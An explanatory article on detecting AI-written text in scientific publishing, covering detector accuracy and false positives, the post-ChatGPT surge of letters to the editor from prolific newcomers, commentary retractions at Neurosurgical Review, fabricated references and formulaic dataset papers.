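An editor deciding about one letter needs a classifier. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, trains one. They start with human documents from 2021 or earlier and have LLMs write a counterpart to each, on the same topic and in a similar form. They then train a neural network to tell the two apart. They run it on millions more human documents, add the ones it misclassifies as AI to the training set along with new AI counterparts, and train it again. Most of the network's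 training is therefore on human writing that looks like AI writing.

Pangram does well in outside tests. Richard She (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, ran it on 1,000 biomedical papers from 2021, and it flagged none. Elazar and Antoniak also found no false positives in their older papers. She then had several LLMs rewrite the abstracts, introductions or discussions of ten human papers. Pangram caught all the text from models it had been trained on, but labelled only seven of ten abstracts from a newly released version of ChatGPT as fully AI-generated. Pangram's developers can retrain it, but it will tend to lag behind the newest models.

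The same study found AI-written passages in 12.4% of 2025 papers, while Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 77%. The first figure comes from 13 well-known journals and the second from a much wider set, which probably explains some of the gap. Most of the rest comes from different definitions of AI use. Pangram is designed to detect passages that an AI wrote, while the word counts also pick up light editing.

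### Why a low error rate can still produce wrongful accusations

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A journal runs it on 2,000 letters. How far the editor should trust a flag depends on how many of those letters are AI-written:

| AI-written letters in the pile | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
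| 20 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 200 | 190 | 18 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 10 | 1% |

In the first row, the classifier labels about 99% of all letters correctly, but an editor who rejected every letter it flagged would be wrong about half the time. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about two of 21 flags would be wrong.

Jabarian and Imas suggest in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that institutions first choose the highest false-positive rate they will accept and then see which detectors can meet it. In their 2025 audit, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on the audit, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

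Editors can get more false positives if they count a "mixed" verdict as AI use. Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, both sometimes give this verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out. The detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI", but false positives were much more common when "mixed" verdicts counted too. In its detector tests, the research group Epoch AI counts only an "AI" verdict as a detection because none of its passages mix human and AI writing, whereas many letters presumably do.

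### Short letters, edited drafts and second-language writers

Detectors have less evidence to work with in shorter texts. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, medium texts ran to 200–500 words, short ones to 80–130 and very short ones to under 50, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. A typical 250-word letter falls in the medium group, where Pangram made almost no errors. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates mostly stayed below 1% even on short texts, while GPTZero and a third commercial tool, Originality.ai, performed poorly on very short ones. Letters to journals therefore seem long enough for the best detector, though the audit used reviews, news, blogs, résumés and novels, not scientific criticism.

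AI editing makes detection harder than length does. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human text with AI-generated text and with human text that an AI had edited. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and spread its words more evenly. Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary and spread its words less evenly, so a detector that has learned to spot generated text may miss it. Measures of style could separate edited text from generated text but were much worse at separating it from human text.

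In *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection*, the obstetrician Matsubara (2025) tested five free AI detectors on a real letter. Matsubara spent about an hour writing a critique of a paper on birth weight, then asked ChatGPT to correct only grave errors and keep the author's style. In a separate session, Matsubara simply told it to edit the letter. The detectors gave both the original and the lightly edited version a 0% probability of being AI-generated, and gave the heavily edited version 89% to 100%.

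For comparison, ChatGPT also wrote a letter from the paper itself, with a hint about which argument to use. Detectors scored that letter 60% to 100%, and two of them rated it less likely to be AI than the heavily edited human letter. The test used one letter by one author, with one try per condition, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Even so, a doctor with a sound objection and clumsy English could ask ChatGPT to edit a letter and get the same score as someone who never read the trial.

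Some newer tools estimate how much an AI changed a text instead of giving a yes or no. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) scores the extent of AI editing in a text, and *MixDetect* (2026) does so word by word. MixDetect's overall score rises with more AI editing, falls when a person reworks AI text, and barely changes when one person edits another's writing. A graded score would suit letters better than a yes or no, but an editor would still have to decide how much AI editing to allow.

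Early detectors had a reputation for mistaking second-language writers' English for AI text. Emi and Spero tested Pangram on 91 essays from an English exam for foreign students and 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and found no false positives. On 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities, the false positive rate was 0.09%. They report a rate of 7.7% for GPTZero on the exam essays. The company that makes Pangram ran these tests of its own product and a rival's, and used only student essays.

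Richard She's results provide some independent support. Pangram flagged passages in 32% of 2025 papers from South Korean institutions and 26% from Chinese institutions, compared with 7.4% from American ones. If it were simply flagging second-language English, it should have flagged some of the 2021 papers too. The more likely explanation is that these authors use LLMs more, often for help with the language. Even an error-free detector would therefore flag more of their work, and a journal that rejected everything it flagged would turn away more authors who write in a second language.

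### What a detector score leaves out

A detector can't show whether the author checked the text. The same AI-written paragraph will get the same score whether the person submitting it spent an afternoon checking it against the trial's appendix or only ten seconds. The score also doesn't show whether the argument is right, since an LLM-written letter may identify a real error in a trial and a letter with a score of zero may be nonsense.

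Invented references are better evidence of carelessness. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers Maxim Topaz and colleagues' audit of nearly 2.5 million papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. An author who had looked up the references would have noticed. But a letter whose references are all real may still misread the trial it criticises.

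## Has AI caused the surge in letters to the editor?

The best-known study of AI and letters began with a letter whose references were real but didn't support its argument. In July 2025 the New England Journal of Medicine published a trial of ivermectin against malaria. Ivermectin is an antiparasitic drug that also kills mosquitoes that bite people who have taken it. The trial's authors included Carlos Chaccour, a physician and malaria researcher at the University of Navarra, and Matthew Rudd, a mathematician at the University of the South in Tennessee. Two days after publication, the journal received a letter criticising the trial, according to Inside Higher Ed's *AI likely driving surge in letters to the editor*.

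The journal sent the letter to Chaccour for a response. *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications*, an article from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, describes two of the letter's objections. The letter accused Chaccour of ignoring an important paper that it said showed mosquitoes becoming resistant to ivermectin, and it cited another paper as evidence that ivermectin doesn't control malaria. Chaccour had written both papers, and neither supported what the letter claimed.

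These mistakes don't prove that an LLM wrote the letter, since people also cite papers they haven't read. The better-known LLM error is to invent the cited paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an article on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

One of the letter's two authors had a more suspicious record. This author had never published a letter before 2025, then published 84 that year, on 58 topics. Chaccour told Inside Higher Ed that he had published 84 papers in his whole career, and perhaps two or three letters.

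At eight hours each, writing 84 of those letters by hand would have taken 672 hours, or about 17 working weeks, not counting any that journals rejected. Someone with few other duties could do that, but it is much less likely that one person knew enough about 58 topics to find real flaws in recent papers on all of them. Chaccour found another author with 234 letters in 2024 and none the year before. Writing those at the same pace would have been a full-time job.

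### What the PubMed records show

Chaccour and Rudd then looked for other authors with similar records. *Robot pen pals*, a November 2025 preprint by Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, analysed the records of all letters to the editor in PubMed from 2005 to September 2025, more than 730,000 of them. The researchers counted the letters published each year, identified authors whose output had grown unusually fast, and calculated those authors' share of each year's letters.

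The number of letters peaked three times. Chaccour and colleagues attribute the first peak, in 2013, to changes in how MEDLINE indexed articles. The second came in 2020 with the pandemic, and the third in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The last surge was especially strong among the "prolific debutantes", a small group of authors who had written very few letters before 2023. Their letters largely displaced those of other authors.

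The preprint also uses two measures of inequality from economics. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all authors publish the same number of letters and approaches 1 if a single author publishes all of them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to check whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squares of each author's share of the letters. If ten authors publish ten letters each, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If one of them publishes 55 letters and the other nine publish five each, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.45 and the index to 0.325, although the total is still 100 letters.

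Chaccour and colleagues found that the split of letters among authors became much more unequal from 2023, which suggests that some people started writing far more than others. If thousands of doctors had each started writing one more letter, or if PubMed had added more journals, the total would have risen without much change in the split.

A rise in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index doesn't mean that a handful of people now dominate letters. With so many authors, the index starts close to zero, so it can multiply and still be far below the level that would worry a competition authority. If 5,000 authors split 22% of all letters equally, they would add only about 0.00001 to the index.

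The preprint concludes that the abnormal growth "seems attributable to the popularization of generative AI". Generative AI probably does explain the newcomers with dozens of letters. The evidence is weaker that it increased the total number of letters, and weaker still that an LLM wrote any particular share of them.

### Who counts as a prolific debutante?

Accounts of the study describe the group in different ways, and some of the figures that circulate don't refer to the same people:

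| Account | Who is in the group | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chaccour and colleagues | Authors whose combined output went from the bottom 5% in 2005–2022 to the top 5% in 2023–2025 | A particularly strong surge, largely at the expense of others |
| Journal Metrics | "Prolific debutante" letter writers, 3% of active authors | 22% of letters published from 2023 to 2025 |
| Marketplace | New authors who suddenly had dozens or even hundreds of letters | A remarkable increase around ChatGPT's release |
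| Pandey | Authors with at least ten letters in their debut year | A 376% increase |

The 22% figure causes the most confusion. Journal Metrics, a website about academic publishing, gives it as the group's share of letters from 2023 to 2025. Other press accounts give about 22% as the share of prolific authors in 2025 alone, up from 6% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. These can't be the same measurement, because yearly shares of 6%, 12% and 22% would average about 13% if journals published roughly the same number of letters each year. The three-year version fits the preprint's definition better, because the preprint also treats 2023–2025 as one period. The yearly figures probably describe a narrower group, such as authors who published more than a certain number of letters in a given year.

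Many letters have several authors, and a letter probably counts towards the 22% if any one of them is among the 3%. The 3% therefore did not necessarily write 22% of the letters on their own.

Being in the top 5% may not take many letters either. Most people who write to a journal probably do so only once. If so, an author might reach the top 5% with three or four letters in three years, far fewer than the 84 that started the investigation. Marketplace's *AI-generated "letters to the editor" are flooding academic publications* (2025) describes everyone in the group as having dozens or hundreds of letters, which seems to confuse the extreme cases with the typical ones.

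The definition also guarantees some of the result, because authors selected for moving from the bottom of the letters table to the top must have published more than before. Some people would have done that in any period, since every year some young doctors start writing letters and enjoy it. A fairer test would apply the same definition to an earlier period, for example to find authors who were at the bottom in 2005–2019 and at the top in 2020–2022, and compare the sizes of the two groups.

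The 376% figure comes closer to a fair test because it compares how many authors published ten or more letters in their first year before and after LLMs became popular. For every 100 such authors before, there are now 476. Pandey takes the figure from a news story in Science but gives neither the number of authors nor the exact years compared. A rise from 21 authors to 100 and a rise from 210 to 1,000 are both about 376%, but the second would matter much more to editors.

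Letters as a whole may also have grown much more slowly than this rise among extreme authors suggests. Among mathematicians on arXiv, the number of very prolific authors rose far faster than total listings.

### Could something other than AI explain the rise?

The 2013 peak came from a change in a database, not a rise in letter writing, and journals new to PubMed could similarly inflate the number of debutantes. A doctor who had written letters for years to a journal that PubMed began to list only in 2023 would look like a newcomer in the data. Researchers could rule this out by counting only journals that PubMed had covered throughout.

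New journals can't explain all of the surge. *Pandora's Box* (2026), a news column in BJPsych International, reports that the debutantes got letters into 1,930 journals. From January 2023 to September 2025, The Lancet printed 175 of these letters, slightly more than one a week, and the New England Journal of Medicine printed 122, slightly less than one a week. PubMed covered both journals long before 2005. Both can be selective about letters, so the debutantes weren't getting letters only into journals that would print anything.

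The pandemic seems a poor explanation for the newcomers, though it may have contributed to the total. Many doctors wrote letters about Covid in 2020, and some may have kept writing letters afterward. But anyone who became a frequent letter writer during the pandemic would have had a substantial record by 2022, and so wouldn't count as a newcomer. Someone who published a single letter in 2021 and saw how easy it was might still count. That experience could explain a few letters a year, but it could hardly explain 84.

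Career incentives are a more serious alternative explanation. Long before ChatGPT, UK medical students could earn credit towards their first job with publications listed in PubMed, and letters were the shortest kind. Pandey also mentions an author who published more than 500 letters in one year, and describes the case as pre-AI. Retraction Watch profiled that author in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out, so an LLM could have helped with some of the letters. Still, people clearly mass-produced letters before LLMs made it easy.

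Incentives that had existed for years can't by themselves explain why so many prolific newcomers appeared after 2022, but they do explain why making letters easier to write would have such a large effect. A university that started rewarding letters in 2023 could have caused a local jump without AI, but many institutions would have had to make the same change at about the same time to affect letters worldwide.

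LLMs could also have increased the number of letters by helping people with something worthwhile to say. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) describes the kind of author who would often look like a debutante in PubMed. A young doctor in Seoul, for example, may have noticed problems in papers for years but never written to a journal because a polished English letter took too long. AI would then have caused the new letters, but they might be good. Help with English could reasonably explain why someone goes from no letters to four, but not how anyone found something to criticise in 58 different topics.

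To try to separate these cases, Pandey proposes defining abnormal letter writing as more than ten letters in an author's debut year and more than five times as many letters as original research papers. A statistician with 12 letters and 40 research papers would not be flagged, but a trainee with 11 letters and two papers would be. The person who wrote the 84 letters would need at least 17 research papers to avoid a flag. Pandey says a flag should only lead an editor to look more closely, because methodologists and trainees can have good reasons to write many letters.

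LLMs remain the most likely explanation for the prolific newcomers. They would explain the timing, the jump in inequality and the implausible range of topics in the extreme cases, and no other explanation accounts for all three. The total number of letters is harder to interpret, because it had already jumped twice in ten years for reasons unrelated to LLMs, and the third jump could have several causes.

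As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the PubMed analysis independently. Pandey, *Pandora's Box* and Journal Metrics all rely on the same study or on news coverage of it, so they don't add evidence about the trend. *Pandora's Box* states as fact that the debutantes used chatbots, but publication counts can't show that.

### How much did the detector test prove?

Chaccour's team also tried to check more directly whether an LLM had written the letters. According to press accounts, they ran 81 letters by one prolific newcomer through an AI-text detector and got an average score of 80 out of 100. For comparison, they ran 74 older letters by another prolific author, which averaged zero.

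The gap is large enough to suggest that the first author used an LLM heavily. It is very little evidence about thousands of other debutantes, because this was one person, and researchers tend to test people who already look suspicious. The average also doesn't show how the scores were spread. An average of about 80 could come from 65 letters that scored 100 and 16 that scored zero, or from 81 letters that each mixed human and AI text.

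The comparison is also weak because the second author's letters were older. Before ChatGPT, practically everybody should score close to zero. By 2025, LLMs were so widespread that a high score no longer set a letter writer apart from other doctors. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) breaks down the estimates by Holzwarth and colleagues, who inferred LLM use from word counts. When they compared sections of equal length, 68% of discussion sections showed signs of LLM use, compared with 32% of methods sections. The discussion is probably the part of a research paper most like a letter, since it is mainly interpretation and argument.

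Estimated LLM use in 2025 was also much higher for papers from countries where most people don't speak English as their first language (72%) than for papers from countries where most do (37%). These estimates include light editing, so they aren't comparable to a detector's score for one letter. But heavy editing can raise that score too, as it did for Matsubara's letter. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025) warn about the same problem in dermatology manuscripts in *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk of human-authored manuscripts being miscredited…*. Some debutantes could therefore get high scores for letters whose arguments are their own.

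A better test would compare letters by a random sample of debutantes with letters by other authors in the same journals and years. If the debutantes' letters had much higher scores, that would be good evidence that LLMs were behind the group's output. If both sets scored about the same, LLMs might still have made the debutantes more productive, but heavy AI writing would not distinguish them from the other authors.

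*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) is the closest thing to a systematic check of short formats. It covers 7,251 open-access articles published from January 2022 onwards. A detector classified 195 of them (2.7%) as containing AI-generated text. The share was 6.7% for invited commentaries, 2.2% for original research and 1.4% for research letters. Research letters are short reports of new data, so their low share is weak evidence about letters that criticise other people's papers.

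The commentaries had three times the rate of detected AI text found in original research, as one would expect if people use LLMs more for writing opinion than for reporting data. But editors had invited each of those commentaries, so AI text can become common in a format without an increase in submissions. A high detector score on letters wouldn't by itself show that AI had increased their number.

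### Why published letters are a poor guide to submissions

PubMed lists only the letters that journals publish. Editors want to know how many letters are submitted, and that number can change very differently from the number published.

Suppose a journal prints 20 letters a month and used to receive 40, all from occasional writers. It now receives another 160 from prolific newcomers. The editor can tell that many of the new letters are bad, and accepts 25% of those from occasional writers but only 6.25% of those from newcomers, so the journal publishes ten from each group. Submissions have risen fivefold, yet the number of letters the journal adds to PubMed each month hasn't changed. The occasional writers now publish half as many letters as before, even though the editor is four times as likely to accept a letter from them as one from a newcomer.

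This would look a lot like what Chaccour and colleagues found, with newcomers gaining at the expense of everyone else. If many journals have a fixed number of places for letters, the growth in letters in PubMed understates the growth in submissions, perhaps by a lot. But an online journal with no page limit could decide to publish more letters without receiving any more. Only journals' own records can show which of these has happened.

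So far, the evidence from submissions is mostly individual cases. Pandey writes that the journal Neurosurgical Review stopped accepting letters for a time because of their volume and poor quality. Morley, Kost and colleagues (2025), in *An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing*, describe one letter received in the summer of 2025 by PRiMER, a journal on primary care education. The editor-in-chief became suspicious because the letter was unusually critical for one about a paper that had already been through review. It read more like a critical appraisal exercise, and it raised limitations that the paper had already acknowledged.

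The letter's authors had signed the journal's required statement that they had not used generative AI. Three detectors estimated the AI share of the text at 46% to 100%, too wide a range to rely on the exact numbers. The editors then looked up the authors on ORCID, a register of researchers and their publications, and found nearly 100 highly critical letters across many fields and research methods.

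Morley and colleagues don't report how many letters PRiMER receives or whether the number has risen, though they say that journal editors have been discussing the problem among themselves. Their case shows that the pattern Chaccour found in PubMed also occurs in submissions to a small journal, but it doesn't show how often.

In a comment under the editorial, Allen Shaughnessy wrote that submitting all these letters still seemed like a lot of work for a line on a CV, unless a bot was submitting them too. It may be less work than he thought. If journals accepted three letters in ten, an author would have to submit 280 to publish 84. At half an hour each, including the online forms, that would take 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks.

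## Who mass-produces letters and commentaries, and what is wrong with them?

Some people were already producing letters in bulk when chatbots were new. Retraction Watch's *Meet the author who has published more than 500 letters* (2023) profiles Viroj Wiwanitkit, who had added 543 items to PubMed in 12 months, the vast majority of them letters. He said he works and writes for four hours every day, which is about two hours and 40 minutes per item, though he has many co-authors and says he mainly supervises.

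ChatGPT came out during those 12 months, but it doesn't seem to have changed his output much. Predatory Publishing's *Why (and how) would somebody write more than a letter every day* (2024) found 414 of his letters for 2023 in Scopus, another publication database, and 345 more by 16 August 2024. The 2024 rate is again about one and a half letters a day.

Wiwanitkit says nobody has ever paid him for this work. He wants to publish in indexed journals, and he chooses letters because they usually cost authors nothing. Many journals charge for a full article, and most of his junior colleagues come from poor Asian countries and can't afford the fee, so a letter may be their only way into PubMed. These are ordinary career motives, and an LLM lets people act on them with much less effort.

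Citations may be another motive. In a comment under the profile, a researcher describes receiving a letter in which Wiwanitkit supported his argument by citing another of his own letters, which he had already cited in four more. The researcher says the journal accepted the letter within two days of the original article's publication, then refused to print a reply that mentioned the pattern. This is one annoyed person's unverified account, but it suggests the journal had little interest in stopping the practice.

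### How Neurosurgical Review filled up with commentaries

Neurosurgical Review, a Springer Nature journal, had this problem on a much larger scale. Letters, comments and editorials rose from 9% of its output in 2023 to 58% in the first ten months of 2024, according to The Hospitalist, citing a report in Science. If its output of other articles held steady, the journal was publishing about 14 times as many of these pieces. Comments made up 70% of Elsevier's Oral Oncology Reports and nearly half of Wolters Kluwer's International Journal of Surgery Open.

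In autumn 2024 the editor-in-chief, Daniel Prevedello, temporarily stopped accepting letters and commentaries. His editorial, quoted in DocCheck's German article about AI in medical journals, *ChatGPT schreib mir ein Paper*, describes an unprecedented rise in submissions over the preceding months and says LLMs were probably the reason. The editorial describes submissions, whereas the PubMed counts cover published items.

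Three authors from one Indian university had published 69 comments in the journal within two months. Nearly all of them seemed machine-written and had little relevance, according to the *Science* report quoted in *On A.I. Commentaries, Elephant Hijinks, and Trump Climate Ignorance* (Simanaitis, 2025). Simanaitis also describes the 70% at Oral Oncology Reports as AI-generated, but that figure counts all comments, whether people or AI wrote them.

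The journal had retracted 129 papers in 2025 by 10 February. Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically* reports that 87 were by researchers at Saveetha University in Chennai, and that two people at its dental college had written 35 of those. Science Chronicle's *129 papers retracted, and recurrent use of a single sentence* (2025) traces many of the others to two medical institutes in Wardha, also in India, where one researcher was an author of 36. Unless their commentaries overlap a lot, these three people were authors on about half of the 129 papers.

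According to the retraction notices, the commentaries were submitted over a short period and their text showed "strong indications" of undisclosed LLM use. The evidence of mass production is good, since the Saveetha pair's commentaries all appeared between 14 September and 14 October 2024, more than one a day. It is harder to tell whether an LLM wrote any particular commentary, because the notices don't include the evidence for this. One of the pair, Sivakamavalli Jeyachandran, admitted using ChatGPT but said it only polished the language. He disputes that failing to disclose this justifies retraction.

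The Wardha authors denied using an LLM and sent the journal reports from Turnitin, a plagiarism and AI checker, showing 0% AI text. The reports don't settle whether they used one, because detectors can miss edited or newer AI text. According to Science Chronicle, the publisher stated in 23 notices that the authors did not respond to the journal, but documents show that both institutes had replied and objected.

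The journal had also accepted all of these pieces. Jeyachandran (2025) says in an email to Retraction Watch that it accepted his commentaries immediately and without comments, then published them all together. One of the Wardha authors told Science Chronicle that his group had submitted when "journal responsiveness was noted to be higher", meaning that they noticed the journal was accepting commentaries and sent more. An editor could have questioned some of these submissions without an AI detector. The journal's contents list for 17 September 2024 on SpringerLink has two consecutive pieces by the same three authors, one on immunotherapy for brain cancer and the other on emerging treatments for cancer and infectious diseases.

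The retractions now extend beyond commentaries to a type of article that should take far more work. In 2026 the journal retracted a systematic review and meta-analysis of robotic surgery for brain haemorrhage, bringing the total above 129. The *Retraction Note* (2026) uses almost the same wording as the earlier notices. It objects to how the authors produced the text and doesn't say that their data or conclusions are wrong. The authors disagree with it.

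*Computer-aided and computer-generated content as reasons for retraction in meta-analyses* (2026), a conference abstract based on Retraction Watch's database, found that journals took an average of 519 days to retract these meta-analyses. The number of retractions rose sharply when generative AI arrived and has since fallen. Editors may have become better at catching the papers before publication, or authors at hiding what they did.

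### Individuals, institutions and paper mills

The best evidence concerns individuals. Retraction Watch's *A student claimed to have a Ph.D. in at least eight letters* (2026) describes a student who published at least 35 letters in a year, on subjects from intensive care to breast cancer. He claimed to have a doctorate in eight of the letters but had only a bachelor's degree. JAMA Oncology and JAMA Pediatrics each retracted one letter for the false credentials, not for flaws in the argument. He didn't answer questions about AI, and Retraction Watch's only evidence that he used it was titles that follow a formula typical of LLMs.

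The case also shows that a degree after an author's name does little to help an editor judge a letter quickly, since eight letters with the false doctorate were published.

Some people who write at this pace have motives other than career advancement. In *36 Preprints Withdrawn*, Bik (2026) describes a self-styled independent scholar whose profile on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, listed 143 items, all dated 2026. He uploaded 107 of them from July to October, nearly one a day. In most of them, he questions the motives or competence of people who look for errors and fraud in scientific papers. Bik is one of those people, so she isn't a neutral witness. By late November, all 36 of his preprints on the server SSRN were marked as withdrawn. An independent scholar has no promotion committee to impress, and nearly all of this output concerns the same small group of people, so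 he seems more likely to be campaigning against them than building a career.

Institutions can also gain from letters, and most of the evidence for this concerns Saveetha. In 2023, Science and Retraction Watch reported that the university had students write thousands of papers during exams, and that inappropriate citations to other Saveetha work were then added. The 69 comments in Neurosurgical Review also cited irrelevant papers by Saveetha researchers. An author who only wanted a longer CV would have little reason to cite unrelated work by colleagues, so this looks more like an institutional practice.

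Science Chronicle found the same sentence, grammatical mistake included, in at least a couple of hundred Saveetha papers. The sentence praises the team's experience and leads into a string of citations to other Saveetha work. In one case, a paper about mouthwash cited a study of a diesel engine running on biofuel. The university's registrar said that the sentence came from one research group that supervised many scholars, that most of the citations were relevant, and that major rankings exclude self-citations. The evidence shows that the two researchers with 35 retractions worked at a university with a history of inflating its metrics, but not that the university told anyone to write commentaries.

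Some of the bulk may also come from training programmes. The physician in Kinshasa whose name was on 16 of the retracted commentaries told Science Chronicle that he coordinates a fellowship for young African neurosurgeons. He explained five of the articles by saying that the fellows had to write about neurosurgery in their own countries, so several commentaries were ready at once. That explanation is reasonable, so a burst of submissions doesn't prove misconduct.

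Paper mills are businesses that manufacture manuscripts for paying customers or sell places on author lists. Investigators have found large suspected mills in ordinary research. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked by one affiliation, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. Nobody seems to have documented a mill that sells letters, so mills are only suspected of playing a role in short formats.

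The prolific newcomers in PubMed are weak evidence that mills are selling letters. A mill would want many customers, each of whom needs a few lines on a CV. Those customers would look like occasional letter writers, so an analysis that searches for people with 84 letters would miss them. Advertisements, payment records, or the same paragraphs under unrelated names would be better evidence.

### What Maier means by a letter mill

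Maier uses the term "letter mill" for an operation that mass-produces convincing but poorly checked criticism of real papers with AI and collects the resulting publications. One person could run it, without customers or fake data. Unlike a paper mill, which has to invent an experiment or at least write up a dataset, a letter mill uses experiments that others have already done and leaves those researchers to find out whether the criticism is right.

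Maier illustrates this with an imagined doctoral student who has just published in a famous journal and receives a polite email alleging a fundamental flaw. The sender has noticed a detail the paper doesn't spell out, made up an assumption to fill the gap and had an AI derive the consequences. The mathematics can be correct and still not apply to the study, because the assumption is wrong. The student has to go back through the data and code to show that it is wrong. Another objection relies on old code from a public repository, which may not be the version behind the published results.

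The term is useful, but it describes behaviour that AI makes easy rather than a known organisation. Lupon and Micicoi propose a similar idea, "synthetic authorship", for authors who publish very fast, jump between unrelated fields and write about all of them in the same style. They say they have no proof of misconduct.

### Objections that fit any paper

Bad letters often contain objections that apply to many studies. Pandey lists complaints about model fit (how well a statistical model describes the data), wide confidence intervals and missing propensity-score matching. Such matching pairs treated patients with similar untreated ones. It can help when doctors chose who got which treatment, but asking for it in a randomised trial is a mistake, because random assignment already makes the groups comparable on average.

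An objection to a paper can be correct but useless. Suppose a trial in a rare cancer has 20 patients, and the tumours of ten of them shrink. The response rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 72%. A letter pointing out that this interval is very wide adds nothing, because the researchers know it and readers can see it for themselves. Halving the width would take about 80 patients, and the researchers' country may not have that many.

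The JAMA letter about Medicare's bundled payments was also about a confidence interval, but it used the interval to show that a particular claim in the paper went too far. An editor could ask whether a letter would still make sense if it were about a different study. The complaint about the cancer trial would, because it fits hundreds of papers, but the JAMA letter would not.

Other letters, like the one to PRiMER, repeat limitations that the authors have already stated. This is an easy mistake to make with an LLM, because someone who pastes in a paper and asks for its weaknesses is also giving the model the authors' own list of them. Every sentence in the letter may be accurate, but a reader who sees only the letter could think that the authors had hidden the limitations.

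Most of these examples come from editors who receive the submissions or authors whose work they discuss. Pandey, for instance, illustrates the complaint about model fit with a commentary on a study Pandey co-wrote. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of letters by prolific newcomers and had specialists grade them without knowing who wrote them. The letters that editors and authors complain about are clearly bad, but it's hard to say what share of the total they make up.

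### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are easier to count. In December 2024, Intensive Care Medicine published a 750-word letter about using AI to monitor patients' blood circulation. Retraction Watch could find only five of its 15 references (*Medical journal publishes a letter on AI with a fake reference*). One of the other ten was supposedly an article in Intensive Care Medicine itself, so the editors could have caught it by searching the journal's website.

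The authors said they had used generative AI to turn a list of PubMed ID numbers into formatted references. This is plausible, because an ID number contains no information about the paper's title, so a model that doesn't look the number up has no basis for the title it produces. The explanation is also easy to check, since the authors should still have the numbers and could identify the ten real papers they meant. Their hospital's press office argued that the letter's content was original and that a correction would have been enough.

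The publisher learned of concerns about the letter in January 2025, but the journal didn't add a warning until 4 November and retracted the letter on 29 November. According to the notice, the peer review also hadn't followed the journal's rules. The corresponding author is a professor of intensive care medicine at a large university hospital and doesn't have dozens of letters on unrelated subjects, so invented references don't show that an author mass-produces letters.

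The largest count of fabricated references so far is *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), a short piece of correspondence in The Lancet and the source of the rate of one paper in 277. It covers nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Topaz's team built an automated system that looked up the papers' references and used AI to separate invented papers from real ones cited under shortened titles. ThePrint reports that the system checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

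Over the whole period, about one paper in 880 contained fake references, and those papers averaged between one and two each. The rate was one in 458 in 2025, well below the figure for early 2026. In these rates, a paper with one fake reference among 40 counts the same as a letter with two-thirds of its references untraceable, though the two are different problems.

The true rate is probably higher. As Practical Neurology notes, the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and a reference to a paper that doesn't exist will often lack one. The researchers also estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed. They couldn't determine the cause, but listed paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possibilities. The steep rise after 2023 makes AI the obvious candidate. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of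 the flagged papers remained uncorrected, so journals had acted on about 45.

### Formulaic papers from public health data

Research papers can be nearly as easy to produce as letters when someone else has already collected the data. NHANES, a large US health and nutrition survey, publishes results from thousands of people. An author can pick one measurement and one disease, test whether they are associated, and write up the result. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Spick, 2025) found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between 1 January and 9 October 2024.

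The main danger is false findings. If people test 100 measurements against 50 diseases, and none of them are related, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance will still produce about 250 apparent discoveries, each of which could become a paper. Spick found that authors failed to account for this risk and sometimes used only part of the data without a clear reason.

Similar papers have used other datasets. Slashdot's *Journals Infiltrated With 'Copycat' Papers That Can Be Written By AI* quotes a Nature report on more than 400 near-duplicate papers in 112 journals and a demonstration that AI-written versions could pass plagiarism checks. The researchers who found the near-duplicates suspected that paper mills might be involved but hadn't shown it.

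The publisher Frontiers responded in May 2025 by requiring researchers who submit health-dataset studies to any of its journals to confirm their results with independent data. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) reports that Frontiers in Pharmacology had rejected 739 submissions based on FAERS, a US database of suspected drug side effects, since July 2024. The journal had published nine since updating its guidelines in 2025. Editors can apply the independent-data rule without judging whether an AI wrote the paper. A similar rule for letters would be hard to write, because a good letter may contain only an argument about somebody else's data.

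## Are AI-written reviews and position papers flooding preprint servers and journals?

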